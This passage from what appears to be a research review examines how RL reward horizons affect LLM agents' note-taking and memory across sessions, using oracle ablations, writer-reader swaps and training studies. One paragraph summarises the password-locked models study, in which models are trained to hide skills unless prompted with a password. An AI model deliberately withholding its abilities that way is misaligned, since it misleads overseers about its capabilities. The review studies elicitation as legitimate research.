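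In another test, the agent trained with the skill bonus solved 71.4% of tasks with an empty library, almost the same as with a full one. But the share of scenarios it solved completely fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, and the average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 16.0. The library made the agent faster and more consistent, but most of its success on individual tasks came from general skill. The agent uses each function as soon as it has written it, so writing one can help immediately as well as later.

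Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, separated the reward for solving a task from the reward for writing about it. Their agent, based on Qwen3-4B, works through three related tasks and revises a document of reusable skills after each of the first two. The returns are

$$G_i^{\text{solve}} = r_i, \qquad G_i^{\text{write}} = \sum_{j=i+1}^{3}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j.$$

The trained agent solved 85.9% of simulated household tasks, 84.4% of shopping tasks and 54.6% of science experiments. The best method without the document reached 83.6%, 77.3% and 46.1%.

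With discounts of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, training performance ended within about a percentage point. Revising the document is a compulsory step that takes nothing away from the task, so the discount doesn't affect whether the agent should write. It changes only the size of the updates and how much the third task counts relative to the second. The similar results therefore don't show that the reach of the reward hardly matters. A discount of zero, which Lu and colleagues didn't try, would leave the writing unrewarded and show how well the agent does with documents it was never trained to write.

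Removing the document altogether while keeping the same series of tasks lowered the reward at the end of training by about three points, though it was still about three points above that of ordinary single-task RL. But this removes both the document and the reward for writing it. An agent that kept the document but wasn't rewarded for writing it might have done as well as the full method, or no better than the agent without a document.

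### Whether the shorter reward did harm

A model that learns to leave good notes under a longer reward has shown that the skill can be taught. It hasn't shown that single-task reward took the skill away. Let $q_0$ be the share of sessions in which the starting checkpoint leaves a useful note without being asked, $q_S$ the share after single-task RL, and $q_L$ the share after RL with a longer reward. Then

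$$q_L - q_S = (q_L - q_0) + (q_0 - q_S).$$

The first bracket is the increase due to the longer reward, and the second is the decrease due to single-task RL. Suppose the starting checkpoint leaves such notes in 10% of sessions, and the longer reward raises this to 40%. After single-task RL, the figure might be 2%, 10% or 15%. The longer reward produces a higher rate in all three cases, but single-task RL lowers the rate below the starting checkpoint's only in the first.

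*Connect the Dots* provides evidence on the first bracket, but for hints that the harness required. LaMer and the skill studies compare a longer reward with a shorter one, which is the left-hand side. None of these studies measures the second bracket.

In some cases, the longer reward clearly taught the model something it had lacked from the start, as with the route-finding model. In another example, from Wang and colleagues, the untrained model readily saved functions but was poor at selecting which ones to save. It saved more functions than the fully trained model, but fewer of them proved useful in later tasks.

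Wang and colleagues also have some evidence against lasting harm from single-task RL. They gave one copy of the model single-task RL first, with a prompt that asked for functions but a library that stayed empty, and then trained it with the library and the skill bonus. It solved 68.3% of tasks, compared with 40.7% for a copy that went straight to the library training. A strong habit against reuse should have made the later training harder. But the first copy had more training in total, and the prompt had kept it writing functions throughout, so a milder bias could have gone unnoticed.

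An appendix to *Connect the Dots* also gives a theoretical reason to expect harm. A very simple agent faces one of two situations and chooses between two actions. The right action for the situation earns 0.6 and the wrong one earns 0.4. If both situations are equally common in training, the agent learns to choose according to the situation. When one situation made up 80% of training, the agent came to prefer the right action for that situation in both, and still did after 800,000 updates.

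Now suppose the two situations are that a later session will follow and that none will, and the two actions are writing a note and stopping. In single-task RL, the extreme case, no later session ever follows. If writing a note lowers reward, the agent may learn to stop in both situations, even when its prompt makes clear that more work is coming. If notes instead raised reward in nearly every training series, the agent might learn to write them whether or not they were useful. The model has only four parameters, so it shows how such a habit could form but not how likely it is in a language model.

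To show that single-task RL does harm, researchers would have to count the useful, unrequested notes an agent writes before and after it and find a drop. Writing a note would have to be optional and use up steps, unlike the compulsory hints and documents. Each task should also fit within one context window, since a longer task might itself teach the model to keep notes in files. To find out whether the drop came from the reward's short reach or from RL in general, researchers could do a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same series of tasks and the same memory but a discount well above the break-even point. If notes become rarer only in the first run, the short reach caused the drop. If notes stay as rare as before in the first run and become common in the second, the short reach only failed to teach the agent to write them.

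## Replacing parts of the memory to find the failure

Memory can fail at any of three steps: writing something down, finding it in a later session, and using it. In the date-bug example, the first agent may never have recorded that the tests need a local database, or may have recorded it too vaguely. It may have written a good note that the next agent didn't open. Or the next agent may have read the note and still run the tests without starting the database.

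The results of *Connect the Dots* don't show which of these steps improved with training. To find out, an experimenter can use an oracle condition, carrying out one step for the agent and measuring how much its success rate recovers.

### What removing the memory leaves open

The simplest test is to remove the memory. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a benchmark, VibeMemBench, in which 11 of 12 pairings of a coding model with a memory system did no better than the model without memory. This could result from a failure at any of the three steps, or from tasks that didn't need memory. If success does fall when an experimenter empties a trained agent's files, the files matter, but the drop doesn't show which step most needs improvement.

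Adding an oracle condition narrows down the cause of a failure. *Magnolia* (2026) tested a computational chemistry agent without memory, with memory, and with the decisive facts pasted into its prompt. With those facts in the prompt, the agent passed the checks it had failed without memory. The agent could evidently do the chemistry and had only lacked knowledge of the project.

An oracle memory can also show that there was little to gain. In *REM* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 solved 23 to 26 of 99 coding tasks per run without memory. It solved 23 with an oracle summary of related work and 24 with an oracle record of that work, with only one run for each. The summary reduced the tokens used per task by 16%, but if an agent had neglected to write it, its successor would have solved hardly any fewer tasks. Running this check first shows whether a missing note was worth writing.

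### The oracle ladder

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, replaced the steps one after another. Their benchmark simulates 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in total, in which a user chats with an assistant and mentions things like a library card number or the name of a budgeting app. Similar facts about other people accumulate in later sessions. The agent then answers questions about the user under three conditions:

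| Condition | Writing | Finding | Using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own memory | Agent's memory system | Agent's memory system | Agent |
| Perfect retrieval | Agent's memory system | Oracle | Agent |
| Perfect context | Oracle | Oracle | Agent |

With perfect retrieval, the agent receives every item in its own store that contains the answer or a competing value, regardless of what it searches for. With perfect context, it receives the original passages from the conversation. The correct value isn't marked in either condition.

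Let $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ be the agent's accuracy with its own memory, with perfect retrieval and with perfect context. The gaps are

$$F = A_2 - A_1, \qquad W = A_3 - A_2, \qquad U = 1 - A_3,$$

where $F$ is the loss from finding, $W$ the loss from writing and $U$ the loss from using. They add up to $1 - A_1$, the agent's total error.

Suppose a coding agent succeeds in 50% of follow-up sessions with its own notes, 70% when the experimenter opens the relevant notes for it, and 95% when the experimenter supplies the relevant passages from the earlier session's transcript. Then $F = 0.20$, $W = 0.25$ and $U = 0.05$. Better search could recover 20 percentage points, but recovering the next 25 would require better notes. If the agent succeeds 45% of the time with no memory, a memory-removal test would show only a 5-point benefit, although better search and notes could raise that benefit to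 50 points.

In coding, $U$ also includes bugs that the agent couldn't have fixed with any amount of information. The split between $F$ and $W$ depends partly on the order of the ladder. Suppose a note is incomplete and the next agent also fails to find it. Perfect retrieval doesn't help because the note is still incomplete, so the whole loss counts as a writing failure. If the experimenter had instead stored a complete note and let the agent search for it, the same loss would have counted as a finding failure. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the ladder a diagnosis that points to a likely step, rather than an exact causal breakdown.

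As a check, they included a system that stores the raw conversation and searches it for relevant passages. It can't lose anything when writing to memory, so its $W$ should be zero. A negative gap suggests that the oracle itself is lowering performance. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, dropped one type of memory from a similar analysis because the agent did worse when given only the correct items than with its usual way of reading them.

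The ladder can separate identical wrong answers by their cause. In one example, the user has a budgeting app, PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank, while someone called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. Asked about the user's bank, six of the seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of them answered correctly with perfect retrieval, so they needed better search. One of these had already retrieved both bank names, but not the passage explaining that CoinWatch was Alex's. The other three answered correctly only with the original passages, so they needed better notes. Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and had stored nothing that connected ZephyrBank to PennyTrack.

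An easier method is to inspect the store after a failure. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check, in order, whether a needed fact was in the store, whether its important details had survived, whether the system had retrieved it, and whether the agent had used it correctly. The judge chose the same type of error as human graders 98.4% of the time. Inspection can show that a fact was missing, but testing whether the agent would have succeeded with it requires an intervention.

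### A better model helps only with the steps it performs

The results for the raw-text system and for a notebook that the model writes itself differ sharply. After 50 sessions, accuracy on simple facts was:

| Model | Raw text with search | Model's own notebook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 69% | 92% |

When the memory is raw text, the search index determines which passages the model gets, so a better model helps only a little. When it is a notebook, the model selects what to keep. All the models had the same instructions, but by the end the notebook had lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o mini, 9% with GPT-6 Luna and 1% with Haiku 5.5.

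One of GPT-4o mini's notebooks is an example of poor writing. The user mentioned being loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence, but the model recorded it as the user's preferred store. A few sessions later, the model added a neighbour's favourite cosmetics brand to the notebook and began to give that brand as the user's favourite. Then, in a single update after session 24, it deleted 86 notes and kept five. The poor writing was a capability limit, since the model was writing after every session as instructed.

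The design of the memory can have as large an effect as the model. GPT-6 Luna lost 9% of the facts from its notebook, but 97% when the harness made it repeatedly merge old sessions into a summary with a tight word limit. GPT-4o mini lost 88% with that design. A large $W$ can therefore come from the harness even when the model is a competent writer.

GPT-6 Luna used clean evidence almost perfectly, with an error rate of at most 3%. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the material that the agent had originally seen, the error rate after 50 sessions rose to 20% for Mem0 and to between 8% and 14% for four other systems, but stayed at 2% for raw text. The ladder's $U$ is therefore a lower bound on errors of use in ordinary conditions. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) divides use further by giving an assistant first the passage that contains a user's preference and then, if it still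 fails, the preference itself. If the assistant succeeds only at the second step, it had trouble understanding the passage, and if it fails again, it didn't act on a preference it had been given.

Accuracy also fell when the agent had to use a fact to do a task, such as writing an email to "my nutritionist", instead of answering a question about the fact. Nothing in the task told the agent to look up the name. A coding agent is usually in this position, because nobody asks it what the test suite needs. It has to suspect that it's missing something before it will search its notes.

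### Whether writing or finding matters more

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compared the two steps by combining three ways of writing with three ways of finding. The memory held raw chunks of conversation, facts extracted by a model, or one summary per session. The system searched by similarity of meaning, by keywords, or by both, with a stronger model then choosing the best results. In every case GPT-5-mini received five entries and answered 1,540 questions about long conversations. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

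| Stored memory | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Both, then reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

The averages for the search methods span 20 points. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of writing at only 3 to 8 points, and conclude that better retrieval would help more than more elaborate writing. Their figure matches the differences between raw chunks and summaries, but extracted facts did so badly with keyword search that the full range there is 13 points.

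The conclusion also depends heavily on including keyword search. Without it, the remaining search methods differ by 3.8 points on average, while raw chunks beat summaries by 7.8 points. In a factorial experiment, how important a factor looks depends on how much its options differ, so one poor search method can make retrieval look like the main problem.

Goyal and Ray reached a different conclusion about notes. They generated 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that no model could guess them. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote notes on every history, and each then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. The accuracy of each combination, in percent, was:

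| Writer of the notes | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |

When the models could see the whole history, Qwen scored 91% and Llama scored 71%. With notes, Qwen's advantage disappeared. Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's. Averaging the two swaps would have made the effect of changing the writer look close to zero. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence the questions needed and Llama's kept 65%, even though Llama's were longer. Having the reader rewrite the other model's notes in its own style didn't help, so the difference was in the notes' content rather than their wording.

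Goyal and Ray then used the same ladder. The losses, in percentage points, were:

| Memory | Finding | Writing | Using | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 3.6 | 46.7 | 8.1 | 58.4 |
| Raw text with search | 36.4 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 45.0 |

Writing accounts for 80% of the loss with notes, and finding accounts for 81% of the loss with raw text.

These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, and for raw text the studies agree. With raw chunks and search by meaning, GPT-5-mini got about 22% of the questions wrong, and Yuan and colleagues traced most of those errors, 15.8% of all questions, to retrieval. Raw chunks lose no information when they are written to memory, so there is little doubt that the failure was in retrieval.

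For summaries and extracted facts, much of the disagreement is about definitions. Yuan and colleagues call an error a retrieval failure whenever the system doesn't supply enough information, even if the information was never stored. They therefore count a summary that left out the answer as a retrieval failure, whereas on the ladder it is a writing failure. They acknowledge that they didn't separately measure what was lost in writing.

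The memories also differed. Yuan and colleagues' agent saw only five entries, so it needed good search. Goyal and Ray's reader received about 111 KiB of notes, which left little to search for. Their writers were small models with a size limit, and GPT-5-mini is probably better at deciding what to keep. A coding agent that reads one short notes file at the start of each session is closer to Goyal and Ray's setup, so its failures are more likely to come from what's in the file.

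The writer still matters with much stronger models. *MemoryTax* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Claude Opus 5.5 each build a store with Zep, a system that organises facts as a graph. GPT-4o mini answered 43% of questions correctly from its own store and 66% from Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 answered 45% from GPT-4o mini's store and 87% from its own. Switching the reader from GPT-4o mini to Opus 5.5 therefore raised the score by 2 points with GPT-4o mini's store and 21 with Opus 5.5's. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), most readers did better with memory written by GPT-5.6 Luna than with memory from the other writers.

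But crossing writers and readers can only detect a difference if the memory is useful. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) ruled out effects of the writer larger than 0.038, but the benefit of the memories on the same scale was close to zero, so the result is weak evidence about writers whose notes do help.

### A bad memory can be worse than none

*The Memory Trap* showed that saved notes can do harm, and a memory-removal test can miss this harm. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, isolates one kind of harmful note, which keeps a conclusion but leaves out the evidence for it. In a typical problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at \$4 each and 9 pens at \$2 each, but a false remark that the pens cost \$27 altogether leads the model to a total of \$55 instead of \$46. The next session begins with a short note that keeps the wrong total but leaves out the prices. The user then says the pens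 subtotal is wrong and asks the model to check it.

The model can't recover the right answer without the prices, so the safe response is to decline. Given an empty note, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 declined every time. Given the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Two of the six other models tested also did worse with the wrong total, while the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined either way. But when the answer had to go in a required number field, as it often does in a call to a software tool, those four repeated the wrong total in 72% to 100% of trials. With an empty note, they never gave that number but sometimes made up another.

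Llama and Grok found the right answer 99% to 100% of the time when given a note of the same length that kept the prices and left out the total. Adding filler to the bad note didn't help, so the content mattered, not the length. For a coding agent, a bad note might be "the test suite is broken". A better note would give the command and the error message, so the next agent could work out that the database wasn't running.

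Harmful notes can hide the value of good ones. If an agent's notes raise later success by 20 points in half of its sessions and lower it by 20 points in the other half, removing them all leaves average success unchanged, and the experimenter may conclude that memory doesn't matter. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked for such harm by collecting tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A judge model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The other 48% may have had causes unrelated to memory, so each task needs repeated runs with and without it.

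### An unread note can't show its worth

The opposite mistake is to treat a good note as worthless because no later session found it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express the value of a stored memory for a given question as

$$V = p \times v,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the system retrieves it and $v$ is the improvement if it does. A note that would add 10 points has no measurable value when $p$ is zero. Deleting it changes nothing, just as deleting a useless note would change nothing, and repeating the test more often won't help.

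The search often fails to return memories that a question requires. On one benchmark of long chat histories, it never returned 61 of the 113 required memories, and on another it missed 67%. On the first benchmark, randomly adding or removing memories left the text given to the model unchanged 52% of the time. Missing one memory could also make the others look useless, because many questions required several at once. Accuracy stayed near 20% until the agent had all of them, then rose to 73%.

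Behnam and Wang's solution is to randomise what the agent sees instead of what the store contains. They reserve some places in the agent's context for memories chosen at random with known probabilities, then compare the answers with and without each memory. They measured the chance that a memory needed to answer the questions would score higher than one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.50, randomising the store gave 0.54 and randomising the context gave 0.66. Nearly all of the improvement came from memories that ordinary search rarely or never returned.

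Someone has to decide which memories to test, and the practical rules that Behnam and Wang tried missed nearly all the important ones. An experimenter who designed the later tasks can choose more easily because they know which facts will matter. But the method can't estimate the value of a note that the agent never wrote. To test the missing note about the database, the experimenter has to write it and give it to the next agent.

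### Poor judgment or lack of motive

A large writing gap means the stored notes lacked something the later session needed. The cause could be poor judgment, a lack of motive, or a harness fault that destroyed a good note, and the ladder would show the same gap in each case.

Lack of motive to write can hardly have affected the results in the experiments by Zhu, Yuan, Goyal and their colleagues, because the harness either had the model write or stored the text automatically. Zhu and colleagues even warned the model in the notebook prompt that "the conversations themselves will be gone". The writing gaps in these experiments therefore measure skill and the design of the memory.

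When writing is optional, agents may not do it at all. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents with memory tools made no use of them in 114 turns, even when the experimenters had seeded the memory. It helps to divide the writing gap accordingly. If an agent leaves a note in a share $w$ of its sessions, then

$$W = (1-w)\,W_{\text{none}} + w\,W_{\text{note}},$$

where $W_{\text{none}}$ is the average gap after sessions without a note and $W_{\text{note}}$ is the average gap after sessions with one. Suppose the agent writes in 10% of sessions, and the gaps are 0.40 without a note and 0.15 with one. The total is 0.375, of which 0.36 comes from sessions where it wrote nothing. This locates the problem more precisely, but still doesn't say whether the agent failed to see the need or didn't act on it.

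Running the same tests on two matched checkpoints, one trained with single-task RL and the other with a longer-horizon reward, can help narrow down the cause. In the first test, one reader, such as the starting checkpoint, uses the notes from each. If the single-task checkpoint's notes help this reader less, single-task RL has left the agent writing fewer or worse notes than the longer-horizon reward did. In the second test, both checkpoints read the same good notes. If the single-task checkpoint benefits less, it is worse at finding or using notes, so a shortage of notes isn't its only problem.

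The oracle notes can also help separate judgment from motive, because they show how valuable a note would have been in each session. Suppose the starting checkpoint writes notes in 30% of the sessions where one would be valuable and in 5% of those where it wouldn't. If single-task RL lowers these rates to 10% and 1%, the agent still recognises when a note is worthwhile but acts on it less often, which is consistent with short-horizon bias. If both rates become 10%, the agent no longer distinguishes the two kinds of session, which looks more like a loss of judgment. The checkpoint with the longer reward shows whether either change is specific to single-task RL.

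## Whether the model could take useful notes if it were rewarded for them

Researchers can also distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of incentive by training an agent with a reward that depends on its notes and measuring how quickly the notes improve. If a short training run produces good notes, the model probably had most of the ability already, and something else must explain why it didn't take good notes before.

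In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt et al. (2024) tried this kind of test on models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained models to hide certain skills unless the prompt contained a password, then used further training to recover the skills without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Training on one hidden skill could also bring back others, including some behind different passwords. Greenblatt et al. warn that the method may be unreliable without good demonstrations.

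A failed training run is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may lack the ability to take useful notes, but it may also take them too rarely for the reward to reinforce them, or the reward may not distinguish the notes that helped from those that didn't.

### A small model trained to keep files

Luo, Mao and colleagues (*Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on four kinds of long task during which the harness may clear the context. In Shop, the agent makes six purchases for a customer, and the harness clears the conversation after each one, even though a later purchase may depend on a preference the customer revealed earlier. In Coding, the agent repairs a bug. In DeepResearch, it answers a question by searching and reading web pages, and in AutoResearch, it builds a predictive model.

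Files remain after the harness clears the agent's context. The harness prompts the agent to write a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes and doesn't clear the context until the agent has written it. The new context names the file but doesn't include its contents, so the agent has to open it. The agent can also keep other files in the same memory folder.

In one Coding task, the agent had to repair the logging in Scrapy, a web-scraping library. By the context change at step 18, it had added a missing method and checked it with a test script. Its continuation file recorded the fix, the script and the next step. The agent read the file at step 19, reran the script at step 20 and submitted a correct patch at step 30. In an AutoResearch task, the agent copied the suggested form into its continuation file without filling it in. After the context change, it opened the blank form, worked out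 from its draft code what it had been doing, and still submitted a valid solution.

The reward comes almost entirely from the tasks themselves, such as whether hidden tests pass. (Two of the environments also have a small penalty for failing to save the continuation file.) With the settings that Luo and colleagues chose, the training signal for an action at step $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - V_t,$$

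where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $V_t$ is a second network's prediction of the reward still to come. There is no discount, so the file from step 18 gets as much credit for the successful patch as the final edit does.

Training took 12,800 episodes and less than 20 hours on eight GPUs. On new tasks, the average success rate rose from 17.4% to 54.4%. Luo and colleagues repeated the training five times and got an average of 55.3% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a lucky run can't explain the gain.

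Much of it may have little to do with files, though. Shop accounts for 21.4 of the 37 points, and a rival method that trained the model to summarise its context did equally well there. In Coding, 94 of the 128 test episodes included a context change. The agent wrote its continuation file and read it back in all 94, but fixed the bug in only 12. In most of its Coding failures, the agent finished a patch that didn't work, and in nearly all the rest it ran out of steps.

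Voluntary notes are a better measure of willingness than the compulsory file. Luo and colleagues counted the episodes in which the agent saved something other than that file, later retrieved it, and then acted on a fact it had saved. The share of episodes in which this happened rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. The prompt included worked examples of the shell command, so the agent had more encouragement than one that has just fixed a bug and is about to stop. Still, the model sometimes completed all three steps early in training, which suggests that it didn't have to learn the skill from scratch.

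### Whether the files caused the success

Luo and colleagues also trained a copy that couldn't learn from its memory actions. They excluded every response that used the memory folder from the agent's updates, but kept the rewards and everything else the same. This copy's average success rate was only 21.1%, close to the untrained model's. Learning to use the memory was therefore essential, but that includes learning to write and reopen the compulsory file, so the result doesn't show how much the voluntary notes contributed.

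A copy trained with the continuation file as its only memory comes closer to showing that. It reached 41.8%, 12.6 points below the fully trained agent, which could also use other files. When the fully trained agent lost access to those other files, its success in Shop fell to zero because it kept trying to write them. The copy trained under the restriction had learned to put everything in the continuation file.

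In the remaining test, the researchers copied the state of the task at the first context change and continued it with the files intact, with the files blank, and with the files replaced by text of the same length from a different task in the same environment. Blank files lowered average success by 14.1 points, with the largest fall, 29.4 points, in Shop. Another task's files lowered average success by 11.5 points. The agent evidently depended on what it had written about the particular task. The fall was 2.6 points smaller with another task's files than with blank ones, perhaps because some notes contained generally useful advice. But those files could also mislead the agent, so the difference doesn't measure the value of such advice.

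All of these runs test ability, because the reward continues past the context change. To test a shorter reward, one would end the sum in the formula at the next context change. In Coding, the continuation file from step 18 would then receive no reward, since the hidden tests run only at the end. The copy that couldn't learn from any memory actions can't replace this experiment. With a shorter reward, an agent would still learn to open and use its files, because doing so helps within the same stretch of work, and only writing them would go unrewarded.

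The memory also disappears at the end of each episode, so the agent learned to write notes only for itself, partway through a task it would soon resume.

### What a failed training run can mean

The same model failed with unfamiliar memory tools. Luo and colleagues gave it six dedicated tools from an earlier method, AgeMem, and trained it with the same tasks, rewards and number of updates. In 261,941 responses, it tried to use the tools 53 times. Only one call worked, and most of the others were malformed. The model made 45 of the attempts in the first quarter of training and one in the last quarter, and it never completed a chain.

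To explain this, the researchers measured how unlikely the starting model found each kind of memory action. For an action made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ after a prompt $x$, the surprisal is

$$s = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Surprisal is given in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and zero means that the model was certain of every token. For retrieving a note, surprisal was 0.076 nats per token with an ordinary file command and 0.474 with the AgeMem tool. For saving a note, it was 1.193 with the file command and 1.398 with AgeMem.

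These differences look small, but they compound with each token. Over 20 tokens, the retrieval figures correspond to a probability of about one in five for the file command and one in 13,000 for the dedicated tool. Unfamiliar names don't fully explain the gap, because giving the shell command a made-up name, with its documentation intact, changed its surprisal by at most 0.013 nats.

Surprisal measures how readily the model produces a particular piece of text when an experimenter has chosen both the text and the point at which it appears. It doesn't measure whether the model would notice that a note would be useful at that point. An agent could assign high probability to file commands and still not know what to write in the file.

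Anyone who had seen only the AgeMem run might have concluded that a model of this size can't manage its own memory. Two further runs show otherwise. In one, the researchers used AgeMem's original training method, which has three stages and also rewards use of the tools directly. In the other, the agent kept its file system but had to edit files through a single unfamiliar tool. The results, in percent, were:

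| Memory and training | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average | Voluntary chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 | 20.9 |
| Files with one unfamiliar tool | 90.6 | 20.3 | 52.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 | 15.6 |
| AgeMem tools, task reward | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| AgeMem tools, original method | 59.3 | 25.0 | 47.7 | 22.7 | 38.7 | 14.1 |

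The model could learn to use the AgeMem tools, but it had tried them too rarely and too clumsily for a reward based on task success to reinforce their use. An agent can also improve a great deal at its tasks without learning to take notes. In the Coding column, the agent that never completed a chain solved as many bugs as the one with ordinary files, up from 10.9% before training.

Training can also stall because the practice tasks are too easy. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to keep short notes on a conversation in which facts change, such as where someone lives, and then answer a question from the notes alone. On artificial conversations, the average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped because nearly every attempt in each group succeeded and there was nothing left to reinforce. On real conversations, the model's correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of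 78.

That is a poor score after apparently successful training, but the model's size may not be the reason. Accuracy was still rising at the last checkpoint, and harder practice conversations might have raised it further. The task is also difficult for much stronger models. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions with the whole conversation in view and 77% from its own notes. Patel's result comes from a single run, and a gain of six questions is too small to support a firm conclusion.

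### Why a reward for later answers can still teach writing badly

Even when the reward covers the sessions that use a note, it may be unclear which note deserves the credit. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* about a model they trained to write memories of long conversations. A conversation may contain hundreds of facts worth keeping, but the reward depends on a handful of questions at the end. Everything the model writes therefore receives the same score, even though most of it has no effect on that score.

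Suppose an agent leaves 20 notes and a later session needs one of them. If that session succeeds, training reinforces all 20. If it fails because the note it needed was wrong, training also discourages the 19 good ones. Over enough attempts, the undeserved credit and blame should roughly cancel if the notes are independent of one another, but the noise can hide a small benefit for a long time.

All-or-nothing scores make this worse. If the agent answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance of containing no successes, and such a group gives no training signal. A reward for remembering facts also favours an agent that stores everything. If the same training improves the model that reads the notes, the score may rise while the notes stay bad. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) likewise argues that the correctness of a final answer can't show which memory operations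 were useful, and trains a separate model to score each step.

Fei and colleagues divide each conversation into chunks of about ten exchanges and score the writing for each chunk separately:

$$s_t = \text{recall}_t + 2\,\text{outcome}_t - 0.3\,\text{growth}_t.$$

The recall term comes from questions about facts that first appeared in chunk $t$. It also includes trap questions, which the model fails if it has stored something useless, such as a greeting. The outcome term comes from questions that draw on several chunks. A judge scores how fully each answer recovered the facts from chunk $t$, so a chunk gets credit only for what it contributed. The last term penalises a memory that grows too fast. The model that answers the questions stays frozen, so only the memory writing can improve.

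The outcome term rewards notes by tracing later answers back to them, even though this formula gives the recall scores of later chunks a discount factor of zero. However, training handles up to five chunks at a time, and a note from an earlier batch can no longer earn this credit. Beyond about 50 exchanges, the incentive to save a fact therefore depends on whether someone judged it worth a recall question.

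The trained model averaged 55.5 across four memory systems, compared with 47.7 for the original model and 54.6 for Claude Opus 5. It also improved on the one system that wasn't used in its training. But the model had learned from a larger teacher before the RL began, and Fei and colleagues didn't test the parts of the reward separately. The results therefore show that a fairly small model can learn to write good memories, but not that a plain outcome reward would have failed.

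Luo and colleagues' agent did learn from a nearly plain outcome reward, with no special method for crediting individual notes. But its episodes had at most 42 steps, and in Shop each correct purchase earned a separate reward, so the rewards soon reflected whether a note had helped. Learning to write notes that might matter in one of the next fifty bug fixes is much closer to the problem that Fei and colleagues describe.

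### Note-taking before and after training

In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write its memory before it knew the questions, as someone writing a handover note must. The model reads a long text in chunks and adds, changes or deletes memory entries. It then answers questions using the memory and can also search the original text. In training, the model produces 16 versions of the memory for each text, and all 16 are tested on the same questions. Each version's reward is its average score on those questions, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls.

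Average scores on 13 benchmarks rose from 59.7 to 75.9. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the agent that wrote no memory and could only search the text. They scored 42.2 without RL and 62.6 with it. Writing a memory was therefore worth 17.5 points before training and 13.3 afterwards. The untrained model could already write useful notes when the harness made it write, and training helped at least as much with the rest of the job. (There was less room for improvement at the higher scores, and the two sources of information may overlap more once the agent searches well, so the smaller benefit needn't mean that the notes got worse.)

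In a harder test, the model follows a person's spending over up to 500 conversations and answers questions about totals. Training on other material raised the score from 30.5 to 38.2, and training on this task raised it to 53.0. The model's arithmetic didn't improve. It added five random numbers correctly about 25% of the time both before and after training. Across 952 answers, the model trained on this task consulted its memory every time, and in 92% of them it didn't search the original text.

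Writing to memory was still the model's weak point. With 50 conversations, it got 57 of 105 questions wrong, and 37 of those errors began in the memory. In one case, it recorded the total of two purchases, 145.50 and 25.99, as 166.49 instead of 171.49, so it got later questions about spending over that period wrong. This is clearly a capability limit, because the model was writing and reading as required.

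An agent may be able to write useful notes without being able to tell which ones are useful. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tested agents that write lessons from past tasks into a playbook. Average success was 54.1 with no playbook and 53.8 when the agent chose which lessons to keep. It was 66.9 when the researchers chose by experiment, including or omitting groups of lessons at random and measuring the effect on practice tasks. Part of this gain came from another step in their method, which generated several playbooks and used the best one, or none. Still, the agents had written helpful lessons that they couldn't pick out. A reward based on later tasks could teach them to do this, because it provides the evidence they lack when choosing.

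### Does training add ability or bring it out?

These studies bear on a wider dispute about whether RL teaches language models anything new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL in mathematics mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original model catches up with the trained one.

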